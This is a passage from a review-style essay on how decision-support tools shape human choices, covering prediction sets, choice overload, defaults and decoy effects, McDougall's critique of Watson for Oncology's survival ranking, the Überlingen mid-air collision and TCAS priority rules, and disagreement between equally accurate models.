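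Babbar, Bhatt and Weller had already compared single predictions with prediction sets. But Cresswell and colleagues point out that the earlier study used images hand-picked to highlight cases in which the single prediction was wrong or the sets were smaller. Over-representing wrong single predictions favours sets, so the comparison can't show which would do better in ordinary use.

### Confining people to the list

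In the Cresswell experiment, participants could ignore the list. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested a version without that freedom. They asked people to label images with the help of prediction sets. In the strict version, people had to choose a label from the set. In the lenient version, they could also click "Other" and choose any label. People did better with the strict version.

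If a set of recommendations contains the right answer 95 per cent of the time, choosing an answer outside it can help only in the other 5 per cent. A person who does so more often than that, or in the wrong cases, loses accuracy. Requiring people to choose from the set therefore improves accuracy only if they are poor at recognising when the set is wrong. A radiologist who has seen an older scan may be good at recognising this.

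Restricting people to the options a system recommends can also hurt those who would have been right on their own. Suppose a physician is right on 80 scans out of 100 when working alone, and on 86 when the software restricts her to its sets of diagnoses. She might get ten more scans right but miss four that she would have got right alone, because the set left out the correct diagnosis. A hospital that looked only at her average accuracy would overlook the four patients who were worse off. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call such cases counterfactual harm. Their method lets a designer limit how often it happens. They tried it on people's answers from two earlier studies and found a trade-off between accuracy and counterfactual harm.

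*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a series of decisions. The researchers recruited 1,600 people to play a game in which fire spreads across a forest of 100 squares. At each step, the player puts out one burning square. A program trained on the game scores every burning square from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The player may choose only squares whose scores are close enough to the best.

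The designers choose a margin, ε, which sets how far below the best score a square can be and still be available to the player. If three burning squares score 1, 0.95 and 0, and ε is 0.1, she can choose either of the first two. If ε is 1, she can choose any burning square, and if it is 0, she usually has just one option. A margin of 0.1 therefore lets her choose between squares with similar scores but rules out those that score much lower. The tool also gives every square except the best a small random boost, which makes it easier to search for the best value of ε.

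At the best margin, around 0.1, players whose choices the program had narrowed did about 30 per cent better than players who could choose any square, and 2.3 per cent better than the program alone. The score depends on how many squares catch fire, so for every 100 squares that unaided players lost over several games, the program would have lost about 72 and the players with narrowed choices about 70. Nearly all of the improvement came from the program, and letting people choose among its best options added a little more.

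Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing one option with a few, and having a few led to slightly better results. But the researchers used the same games to find the best margin and to measure the improvement, which tends to exaggerate the improvement. They also didn't test a version that showed the same shortlist but let players ignore it. They call the game a toy and say the result may not apply to real tasks.

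### Do more options mean overload?

Choice overload is the idea that people with too many options choose badly, put off choosing or end up less satisfied. The best-known evidence is a supermarket experiment in Iyengar and Lepper's *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000). About 30 per cent of the shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, compared with 3 per cent of those who stopped at a display of 24.

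Later experiments did not reliably find the same effect. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined the results of 50 experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between studies. In *Choice Overload*, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) traced much of this variation to four factors: how complex the set of options is, how hard the decision task is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and what they are trying to achieve.

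These meta-analyses do not support a general rule that more options lead to worse decisions. They also mostly concern consumers, for whom buying nothing is not an error in the way that missing a tumour is for a physician. But the conditions that make overload more likely are common in control rooms, where a single option can be a complicated switching strategy for a whole day. TenneT used a fixed shortlist because it was worried about overload, both from unfamiliar strategies and from the number of them.

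Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with a less efficient method that produced longer sets, averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, and accuracy fell from 59.1 to 56.9 per cent. This doesn't necessarily mean that the longer sets overloaded people. People did about equally well with sets of a given size in both versions, but the longer version had fewer sets with only one answer, which is where they did best. They also did worse on examples with long sets even when they saw no set, because those examples were harder. The drop is also small, given that each figure has a margin of error of more than a point.

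### When a list beats the top answer

A list can improve accuracy only if operators pick the right answer from it often enough. Let t be the share of cases in which the tool's top answer is right, c the share in which the right answer is anywhere on the list, and p the share of those listed cases in which the operator picks it. An operator who always chooses from the list is right in c × p of all cases, so the list is better than the top answer alone only if p is greater than t/c.

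The table works this out for the top-three lists in the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues.

| Task | Top answer right (t) | Right answer in top three (c) | Share people must pick correctly (t/c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 88% |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 71% |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 93% |

On the emotion task, people with the top-three list were right 55.4 per cent of the time. Even if all their correct answers came from the list, they picked the right answer only 59 per cent of the time when the list included it, well short of 71 per cent.

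A list helps most when the top answer is often wrong but the right answer is usually elsewhere on the list. If the top answer is right 40 per cent of the time and the list contains the right answer 90 per cent of the time, the operator needs to pick the right answer in only 44 per cent of the cases where it is listed to do as well as she would by always accepting the top answer. With a very accurate tool, she has to pick it nearly every time for the list to help. A conformal set partly solves this problem by shrinking to one answer when the tool's confidence is high. When Cresswell and colleagues replaced their object-recognition model with a weaker one, people gained much less from the conformal sets, because fewer of them contained a single answer.

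The calculation assumes that an operator who sees one recommendation always accepts it. Real operators sometimes reject it, rightly or wrongly, as most of the pilots in the automatic group did when the suggested route was poor. If operators can recognise bad advice, a single recommendation does better than t implies. The calculation also doesn't apply directly when operators may choose an option that isn't on the list, because they can then be right even when the list omits the correct answer.

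How often an operator picks the right option from a list depends on what the operator knows that the tool does not. Most experiments provide little evidence about this because they don't study professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and 20 of them used novices. A radiologist might pick the right diagnosis from three far more often than a paid volunteer picks the right emotion for a Reddit comment. But she might also gain less from the list if she would have thought of all three anyway.

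A list takes longer to read than a single answer, but it can save the operator from considering every other option. In the Cresswell experiment, conformal sets made people clearly faster only on the name task. On the emotion task, people with no help were fastest on average. Participants could take as long as they liked, so the experiment does not show what happens in an emergency. Under time pressure, people tend to stick to one way of solving a problem even when it is a poor one. The time available to compare strategies may range from an hour for a controller planning the next day's grid to only a few minutes for a pilot approaching a storm.

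### When the options differ by criterion

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks whose answers can be scored or marked right or wrong. The pilots' fourth case was an exception. On a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, they could pass a thunderstorm to the north or to the south. The southern route took three minutes longer and used about 2 per cent more fuel, but it was safer because the storm was moving north-east. Ten of the 30 pilots went south, 17 went north and three kept to the original route. Layton and colleagues do not call any of these choices a mistake, and they conclude that pilots need to be able to explore alternatives themselves because their preferences differ.

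The automatic version of the tool suggested going north, and seven of its ten users did so, compared with five of ten in each of the other groups. That difference is too small to show that the suggestion had any effect. But if the tool had offered only the northern route, a pilot willing to lose three minutes to stay clear of the storm would have had to work out the southern route herself or accept a plan she liked less. If researchers had scored her only on fuel and time, they would have counted her acceptance as a success.

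When options involve trade-offs, a list is useful even to an operator who never corrects an error, because it lets her choose by her own priorities, whereas a single recommendation uses the designer's. For instance, the controller who had time for only four switching actions needed to see plan D, which no weighted sum would have recommended.

The length of the list also means something different. Prediction sets shrink as a model becomes more accurate, and a perfect model would always show one answer. Perfect figures would not shorten a list of trade-offs, because plans A, B and D would all still be on the Pareto front. An operator used to prediction sets could therefore misread a long list of trade-offs as a sign of uncertainty, even though every figure on it may be quite certain.

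Some of the findings also apply in control rooms. The wrong figure can mislead an operator however many options she sees, and noticing that a good plan is missing from the list is as hard there as in a labelling experiment. The Cheyenne case also suggests that people with several options don't always weigh the criteria against each other. The pilots who rejected the western route did so because of turbulence alone, without comparing the two routes as a whole.

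Researchers would need another measure of success to find out whether several options improve decisions of this kind. They could record how often people choose a plan that another plan dominates, or ask people for their priorities beforehand and check whether their choices match. The radiotherapy studies by Craft and colleagues and by Kierkels and colleagues come closer to answering this, since they compared trade-off navigation with ordinary planning. But the people who used navigation also had better software for finding plans, so the studies do not show how much of the benefit came from having more options.

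## How do the shortlist, the default and the labels steer the choice?

A list of trade-offs lets an operator choose by her own priorities, but a designer has already decided which options appear on the screen, in what order and under what names. The operator can still reject them all. A controller can draw up her own switching plan, and a physician can prescribe a drug that the software never listed. Even so, these design decisions can change what operators choose, sometimes by a large amount.

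### Which criteria count and which options are cut

In the overloaded-line example, plan A left the line at 80 per cent of its limit and took five switching actions, while plan B left it at 98 per cent and took one. A controller who sees both figures has to weigh them. If the tool computed only the loading, it would rank A first, and if it counted only the actions, it would rank B first. In either case the controller would not see the trade-off, because the designer would have settled it by choosing the criterion.

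Medical software has the same limit. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician’s autonomy in the face of AI support*, point out that a tool depends on what somebody could measure and record. A factor missing from the data can't affect the tool's recommendation, even if it is what the patient cares about most. In their view, physicians have professional discretion because general rules can't cover every patient's circumstances. A physician therefore may, and sometimes must, depart from a recommendation if she has good reason to think it isn't the best for this patient.

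The designer cuts most of the computed options, and the number left can change what people do. In a 1995 experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, described in Collins's *More options, more action* (2025), family physicians considered a patient with osteoarthritis. When they were deciding about one medicine, 72 per cent prescribed it, but when they were deciding between two, only 53 per cent prescribed either. Some apparently found the choice between the two so hard that they prescribed neither.

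A newer trial points the other way. Altinger, Maher and colleagues, including Collins, randomly varied whether physicians saw one appropriate alternative or several (*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, 2025). According to RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making?* (2025), 402 American physicians took part, and 62 per cent of those offered two or more alternatives chose a better option, compared with 44 per cent of those offered one.

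Part of this gain may come simply from having more good options to pick from. A physician who picked blindly between her original plan and one good alternative would improve on the plan half the time, and with two good alternatives she would do so two-thirds of the time. If so, a designer can move people towards a kind of treatment by listing more versions of it. The Stanford University News Service quotes Redelmeier and Shafir as calling the psychological factors "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions".

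### Order, defaults and labels

The best evidence on the effect of list order comes from outside decision support. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) studied a weekly email in which the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, lists new economics papers. The order was effectively random, yet the papers at the top were about 30 per cent more likely to be viewed, downloaded and cited over the next two years.

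The figure doesn't transfer directly, because an economist can read several of the listed papers, whereas a controller can carry out only one plan. Tools also rarely list options at random, so an operator who leans towards the top option may be sensibly trusting the ranking. She goes wrong mainly when the designer ranked the options by a criterion she doesn't share.

There is direct evidence on defaults from professionals using hospital software. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran a randomised trial in two hospitals of hepatitis C screening for patients due for it under the guidelines. In the comparison group, a pop-up alert prompted the doctor, who needed extra steps and clicks to order the test. In the other group, the order was the default. The trade magazine CLP reports that screening rose from 42 per cent to roughly 80 per cent. Shivan Mehta, one of the researchers, said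 the team had expected an increase but not such a large one, because the alert was already reminding doctors.

Other defaults have had much smaller effects. In an earlier project, a change to the default display of medicines in a health record system raised generic prescribing among internal medicine physicians by 5.4 percentage points. Defaults differ in how hard they are to override and in how strongly people already prefer another option.

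Guidelines also recommended the screening test, so the trial shows that a default can get doctors to do what they already had reason to do. It doesn't show that they would accept a harmful test as readily. With Pareto-optimal plans, no guideline makes any one plan right or wrong, so if a tool preselects plan A, a controller without firm priorities has little reason to change it.

The wording of an option can matter as much as its position. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked physicians to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival, but about one patient in ten died during or soon after it. 84 per cent of the physicians chose surgery when the descriptions gave survival rates, but only 50 per cent did when they gave the equivalent death rates. A designer could likewise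 accurately label plan B either "fewest switching actions" or "highest loading".

### How a third option changes the choice between two

Suppose 100 controllers see only plans A and B and split evenly between them. The designer then adds plan C, which is worse than B on both criteria but worse than A only on loading. Nobody has a reason to choose C, so adding it should not change the split between A and B.

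In many experiments, adding an inferior option moves people towards the existing option that clearly beats it, here B. Psychologists call this the attraction effect and the inferior option a decoy. Plan E, with a loading of 83 per cent and six actions, would be a decoy for A and shift choices towards A instead, because it is worse than A on both criteria but has a lower loading than B. The shares in the table are invented to show the pattern.

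| Plans on the screen | Choose A | Choose B | Choose the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 50 | – |
| A, B and C | 40 | 58 | 2 |
| A, B and E | 58 | 40 | 2 |

The figures for A and B are the same in every row. A controller who prefers A to B has no reason to reverse her preference when C appears, unless she learns something new about A or B from its presence. A designer could get more controllers to choose B by adding C, without hiding A or changing any figures.

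A tool that removes dominated plans would drop both decoys. But a plan can stay on the Pareto front because of a criterion the operator doesn't care about. In the earlier example, plan C stayed on the front once travel was counted, because the control room could carry it out without sending a crew. If a crew is already at the substation, the controller can ignore travel, and C is a decoy for her even though the software still offers it.

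Researchers disagree about how widely the effect occurs. *The Limits of Attraction*, by Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), reports 19 studies in which people saw or experienced at least one feature of the options, or were told about it without numbers. Frederick and colleagues found attraction effects only when they described options numerically. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) also describes the human effect as large with numerical options, and notes that animals show it too, which makes its absence with other kinds of options puzzling.

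These doubts should not much reassure designers of control-room software, because a table of loadings and switching counts is the kind of display in which the effect appears. Most of the evidence, however, concerns consumers. In *Are More Options Always Better?*, Schwartz and Chapman (1999) tested the effect on 40 internal medicine residents, who chose medications in three patient cases. A study this small can't establish how strong the effect would be in a hospital's ordering system.

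People tend to favour the middle option, so adding a new extreme can change their choice by changing which option is in the middle. This compromise effect does not require an inferior option. In one consumer experiment, people split evenly between a camera at about $170 and a better one at about $240. When the experimenters added a third camera at about $470, 57 per cent chose the $240 one, and the rest split about equally between the other two. Among those who chose one of the original cameras, the share choosing the more expensive one rose from half to almost three-quarters.

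Pareto-optimal plans for two criteria can always be ordered from best on one criterion to best on the other, so a shortlist of three or more has at least one plan in between. When the screen shows A, D and B, D is the compromise. If the designer adds a do-nothing plan for reference, with a loading of 140 per cent and no switching, B is no longer at the end of the list and may look more moderate. No experiment has tested this with grid controllers.

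Two similar options can also push people towards a third. According to *The Context of Available Options Affects Health Care Decisions*, health professionals choose a given treatment more often when it appears beside two similar alternatives than when it appears beside only one of them. The study extended the question to more realistic cases with 155 psychiatrists, 149 gynaecologists and 89 nurse managers. The likely reason is that choosing between two similar options is hard, and picking the third avoids that choice. Grouping switching strategies by substation, as GridOptions does, should reduce this problem by keeping very similar strategies from appearing together on the shortlist.

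### McDougall on ranking by survival

These effects can do harm when some options serve the operator's purpose better than others. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argues that this is the case in medicine, because ranking the treatments means answering a question that belongs to the patient. Her example in *Computer knows best?* (2019) is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system developed with oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. It labelled cancer treatments green (recommended), amber (for consideration) or red (not recommended), and ranked them by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer coming back.

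McDougall starts from shared decision-making, the widely accepted ideal that doctors contribute medical knowledge and patients contribute their values. The best treatment for one patient may therefore be wrong for another with the same condition, since some people want to live as long as possible and others would rather avoid months of severe side effects. Watson ranked treatments as if everyone wanted the longest life, whatever the individual patient valued. Nothing in the system encouraged doctors and patients to notice this value judgement, so they might think the computer had worked out the right answer.

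Suppose treatment X gives a patient 30 months to live, 10 of them with severe side effects, and treatment Y gives her 24 months, one of them with severe side effects. A ranking by survival puts X first. If a month without severe side effects is worth 1 to her and a month with them is worth q, then X is worth 20 + 10q and Y is worth 23 + q. Y is therefore better if q is below one-third, but the doctor can't learn this patient's q from a clinical trial.

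Disease-free survival isn't quite the same as length of life, although McDougall treats Watson's ranking as maximising lifespan. A treatment can delay a cancer's return without making the patient live longer, so even a patient who wanted only to live as long as possible might have wanted a different ranking.

McDougall argues that the patient's values should shape the ranking itself. She considers the defence that doctor and patient could discuss values once they had the list, but replies that this gives the patient a smaller part in the choice. She thinks a tool that gave only one recommendation would be even worse.

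Her remedy is value-flexible design, in which the ranking responds to the individual patient's goals. She distinguishes this from value-sensitive design, an established method of building human values into technology, because people using that method have mostly concentrated on values that a whole community shares. As a precedent, she cites an urban planning simulation whose designers let opposing groups state their own values and judge the alternatives by them. She adds that many doctors don't involve patients much at present, and that a tool that asked about treatment goals could prompt them to do so.

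### What survives the replies

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci (2019) argues that McDougall confuses AI with machine learning, underestimates how far such software could personalise medicine, and fails to separate advice from decisions.

The objection about terminology doesn't affect McDougall's argument, since a ranking by survival favours survival whatever the software is called. On personalisation, Di Nucci argues that machine learning is well suited to accounting for patients' different values, and that a general argument shouldn't rest on one version of one product. The second point is a fair criticism of how far she generalises from Watson. But McDougall asks for the kind of personalisation that he says is possible, so on this point he supports her remedy.

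His more serious argument is that Watson only advises, by providing evidence, and the clinician decides together with the patient. Doctors have always presented options in some order and may always have pressed their own preferences, so he finds it odd to start worrying when a computer does this. He hopes that the supposed neutrality of algorithms might even help, though he adds in a footnote that they can entrench human bias.

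He is right that a hospital should compare Watson's ranking with what its oncologists would otherwise have said, not with an ideal conversation. But if a default can nearly double a screening rate, advice can still affect the choice when a doctor has the last word. A ranking by survival also cannot be neutral between patients who want different things. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, themselves soften the distinction. They note that Watson supports the decision partly by producing its own prioritised list, so its influence can range from very little to full control.

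They also show why high agreement with oncologists is not enough to judge Watson's advice. In a study from India, Watson agreed with a group of experts in 96.4 per cent of lung, 81.0 per cent of colon and 92.7 per cent of rectal cancer cases, but the researchers counted agreement whenever the experts' treatment was in the green or amber category. In Thailand, where overall agreement was 83 per cent, the researchers attributed some of the disagreement to local oncologists' preference for guidelines from outside the United States, especially for stomach cancer. None of these figures measures whether the treatments matched what patients wanted.

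Di Nucci ends with the worry that, under McDougall's remedy, including the patient's point of view in the calculation may make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. This fits poorly with his claim that machine learning is well suited to including patients' values, but it is his best point. If the software combined survival and side effects using the patient's q and showed only the final ranking, her doctor couldn't tell whether Y came first because of the evidence or because of q. A tool can avoid this by showing the two survival figures and the months of side effects separately, and letting the patient see how the ranking changes with q.

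In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes (2021) try to make the dispute testable. They use the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's account of autonomy, which separates decisional autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions, from practical autonomy, the capacity to act on them effectively. They argue that the way Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy, and the way it produces knowledge might affect practical autonomy. For example, a patient could choose entirely by her own values and still fail to achieve her aim because the survival estimates came from patients unlike her.

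They propose measuring value-congruence, which researchers already use to study patient decision aids. It compares the treatment a patient chooses with her values. If patients whose doctors used Watson ended up with less congruent treatments than other patients, McDougall's fear would be well founded. However, the measure would miss some failures. A patient might adjust her stated values to fit the green option after seeing it. And if the list left out palliative care, she could choose the listed treatment that best matched her values and still not get what she would have wanted.

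McDougall's core claim holds despite these replies. Ranking treatments by one criterion is a value judgement, and putting a doctor between the tool and the patient doesn't remove it. Her claim that the ranking threatens patients' autonomy is a prediction about how doctors and patients use the list, so it needs the kind of evidence that Debrabander and Mertes describe.

### Choosing a goal instead of an action

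An operator may have her own reasons to let a criterion replace her decision. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how people instruct a machine when they can profit from a lie. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls totalled 35 and the highest possible report was 60, so a participant could gain at most 25 cents by cheating.

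In the first experiment, with 597 people, some reported the rolls themselves and the others had to delegate the reporting to a program. They gave their instructions in one of three ways:

- **Rules:** they stated which number the program should report for each possible roll.
- **Examples:** they chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of past reports for the program to learn from.
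- **A goal:** they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95 per cent of the people who reported for themselves were honest. Among those who delegated, the figure was about 75 per cent with rules, 50 per cent with examples and 15 per cent with the dial. In a second experiment, with 801 people, those in the three delegation groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. The results among those who still delegated were very similar.

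The dial figure may exaggerate the difference in honesty between the dial and the other methods. Köbis and colleagues counted people as honest only if they chose the "maximize accuracy" end, so someone one notch away counted as a partial cheat. By this definition, six of the seven dial positions were dishonest, compared with two of the three sets of examples. But the main findings also held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls themselves, so they do not depend on this definition.

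Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can avoid spelling out the lie. A person who writes the rule "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to face what she is doing, but if she turns a dial towards profit, the program works out which rolls to misreport. In later experiments, people wrote instructions for the same task in ordinary language. Only about a quarter asked for cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people, which suggests that delegating to a machine was not itself the cause.

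Many tools that offer competing recommendations present a similar choice. A controller may select "lowest cost" without stating that she accepts a higher risk of a blackout in a certain town. The experiments suggest that she might accept a risk by selecting a label even if she would refuse to write out the same risk as an instruction. They don't show that she would, because the participants were members of the public playing for pennies, whereas a controller rarely keeps the savings and may lose her job over a blackout.

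The participants who used the dial also saw its effect on the reports only after setting it. A controller using GridOptions sees the loadings and switches for each strategy before choosing, and a physician moving a radiotherapy slider sees the dose distribution change. If the vague goal is tempting because its consequences are hidden, showing them should make it less tempting. Köbis and colleagues did not test this, but they recommend avoiding controls that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret an instruction.

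### People who never see the options

The patient in McDougall's example can talk to the doctor who has the list, but the people who live beside an overloaded line usually can't talk to the controller. They don't know that other plans existed, and nobody asked them how to weigh a cheaper plan against a safer supply. Even a controller with none of the biases in this section could be choosing among options that reflect only the network company's priorities.

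Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that, for this reason, research on human oversight has the wrong focus. Such research usually examines whether the professional who operates the system exercises sound judgement. Ji thinks the central question is whether the person subject to that judgement can still understand, question and reshape the decision. By the time a professional looks at the screen, an institution may already have turned need into a predicted cost, merit into a score and opportunity into an eligibility threshold. Those definitions determine which futures are available to the person being judged.

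Ji is also dissatisfied with recourse, which gives people a way to reverse an unfavourable decision. A rejected applicant might learn, for instance, that a higher income would have got her the loan. Recourse leaves the institution's target unchanged and comes only after the options have been set. Ji wants institutions to keep durable records of the assumptions and values behind recommendations, to keep alternatives visible before anyone makes an irreversible commitment, and to help people return to paths that a bad recommendation closed off.

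Ji's argument is conceptual and mainly concerns life-changing choices, such as a career, where people are still discovering what they want. In the opening examples, a security guard's chatbot invents a publishing contract for his poems, and a student picks computer science just as AI reshapes its entry-level jobs. Both people are choosing for themselves, so neither case closely resembles a controller who chooses on behalf of a town.

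The operator still matters when the concern is for the person affected. Funer and Wiesing argue that a physician's freedom to reject a recommendation exists for the patient's sake, and that a patient with a compliant doctor loses that protection. A controller planning tomorrow's grid can't ask every household what matters to it, as a doctor can ask a patient, so the company has to consider residents' interests earlier, when it decides which criteria to compute and how to break ties. Some of the millions of tied strategies in the Dutch study might put different towns at risk, and if a tool displayed only one of them, neither the controller nor the residents would know that anyone had chosen between them.

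## What should an operator do when two sources of advice contradict each other?

In most of the cases so far, one tool supplied all the options. Operators also get advice from separate sources, such as a colleague, an instrument or a second tool, and these sources may recommend opposite actions. Aviation now has a fixed rule for one such conflict, but the rule was still unclear in 2002, when two aircraft collided.

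### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels approached each other at right angles near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both were at 36,000 feet, and the same air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for them. Each aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of the ground. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

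| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The Tupolev begins to descend; TCAS calls "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 22 | TCAS calls "increase descent" in the Boeing |
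| 13 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS calls "increase climb" in the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

When TCAS first called for a climb, the Tupolev's copilot, who had no assigned duties on that flight, said "It says climb". The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew continued the descent they had just begun. The controller then told them the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. The two aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

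### Why mixing the sources was fatal

A TCAS unit sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, altitude and closing speed. Every second, it recalculates the time left until the closest approach. At cruising height, it warns of traffic when 48 seconds remain. If the predicted vertical gap is still too small at 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The units in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Over Überlingen, the Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so its crew was told to descend.

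The controller did not tell the Boeing crew to change height, so following him meant staying level. The table shows what would have happened under each combination.

| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev climbs** | They miss | They miss (both crews follow TCAS) |
| **Tupolev descends** | They miss (both crews follow the controller) | They collide |

The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had followed the controller. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would probably have passed safely below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet. But the Boeing crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev crew followed the controller, who did not know that TCAS had issued any advisories.

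TCAS can reverse its advisories if a crew does the opposite of what it called for. The version on these aircraft did so only after the aircraft told to climb was more than 100 feet below the other. Because the two were descending at almost the same rate, they were still within 100 feet of each other vertically eight seconds before the collision, and TCAS did not reverse its advisories.

### How the investigators divided the causes

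German law limits the BFU to preventing future accidents, so its report does not assign blame or liability. It names two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew kept descending against the TCAS advisory. It also traces systemic causes to the company that ran the control centre and the bodies that wrote the rules.

The controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was covering two workstations on two radio frequencies and trying to arrange a delayed aircraft's landing at another airport. A visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision was off for maintenance, and he didn't know. The maintenance had also cut his direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own screens and tried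 eleven times to call him.

The controller's role made him responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, and his delay helped cause the collision. But other people had removed much of what would have helped him notice the conflict in time, which weakens the case for putting most of the moral blame on him. The BFU found the Tupolev commander's decision understandable from his point of view. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the BFU criticised the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide most widely, and Skyguide accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management.

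The rules on TCAS were contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual treated the controller's instructions as the main protection against collisions but prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean the controller had priority. Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The Tupolev crew had never practised responding to TCAS in a simulator.

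### When a fixed priority rule works

Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey a resolution advisory whatever the controller says before, during or after it, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In 2004 BFU added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory. Code7700's *Case Study: DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on a website for pilots, reports that ICAO now agrees TCAS takes priority.

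A fixed rule suits this situation partly because there is so little time. The Tupolev crew had 36 seconds, and checking with the controller would have used up much of that. The task is also narrow, because TCAS only has to get two aircraft to different heights, and it measures what it needs to do that. The pilots couldn't reliably judge the other aircraft's height by eye at night, with the two closing at about 700 knots. BFU accepts that the pilot should have the final decision in principle, but says that no pilot has a better basis for making it than TCAS.

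The strongest reason for the rule is that TCAS coordinates its advice to the two crews. "Climb" is good advice for one crew only if the other doesn't climb too. Even a pilot with good grounds to trust the controller should therefore follow TCAS, because the other crew will be following it. A rule that always favoured the controller could also have prevented one crew from following TCAS while the other followed the controller, but it would have made TCAS useless when the controller has made a mistake, which is when it is meant to help.

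Operators may need to rank more than two sources. The Tupolev manual gave ground-proximity warnings priority over TCAS, because a descent to avoid another aircraft could take the plane into the ground.

### Following the source with the better record

Most operators who get contradictory advice have no such rule, and many don't need one to coordinate with others. When a physician's reading of a scan differs from her software's, nobody else is relying on her to follow the software. She usually has more than 36 seconds, and she may have information about the patient that the software lacks. She can therefore consider which reading is more likely to be right.

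In *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, McLennan, Meyer and colleagues (2022) asked new medical students at two Munich universities what should happen if a physician and a well-tested, accurate algorithm differ about a treatment decision. Of 833 students, 82.5 per cent agreed that the physician's judgement should be followed, 8.4 per cent that the algorithm's should be, and about 30 per cent that the patient should choose between them. Students rated each statement separately, so they could agree with more than one.

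The students were in the first days of their course in October 2019, and about two-thirds didn't feel well informed about AI in medicine. Their answers reflect beliefs from before clinical training and before physicians had today's AI systems.

We can't tell whether the majority was right without figures that the question left out. Suppose a physician and a tool each classify the same scans as showing a tumour or not. The physician is right on 80 scans out of 100, the tool is right on 90, and their errors are independent.

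| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Physician wrong** | 18 | 2 |

The physician and the tool disagree on 26 of 100 scans, and the tool is right on 18 of those 26, or 69 per cent. A physician who always follows her own judgement therefore makes ten fewer correct diagnoses per hundred scans than one who always follows the tool. She needs a specific reason to overrule it, such as an older scan that the tool never had.

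The students have a better case if the disagreement is about values. The survey asked about treatment, and McDougall argues that the best treatment depends partly on what the patient wants. The physician may know what the patient wants, but a student who gives that reason should perhaps also have agreed that the patient should choose.

### Equally accurate tools that disagree

An operator can't use past accuracy to choose between two sources with the same record. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which machine-learning researchers call model multiplicity. Two developers may train their models on different samples or give them different inputs, and even a different random starting point can produce a different model. Two models can have the same overall accuracy but give different answers about a particular person.

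Suppose two tumour-detection tools each classify 90 of the same 100 scans correctly. They could disagree on anywhere from no scans, if they make the same ten errors, to 20, if none of their errors overlap. When they disagree about whether a scan shows a tumour, one of them must be right. Because the tools are equally accurate overall, each is right on exactly half of the disputed scans, so an operator who uses overall accuracy to choose between them does no better on those scans than by tossing a coin.

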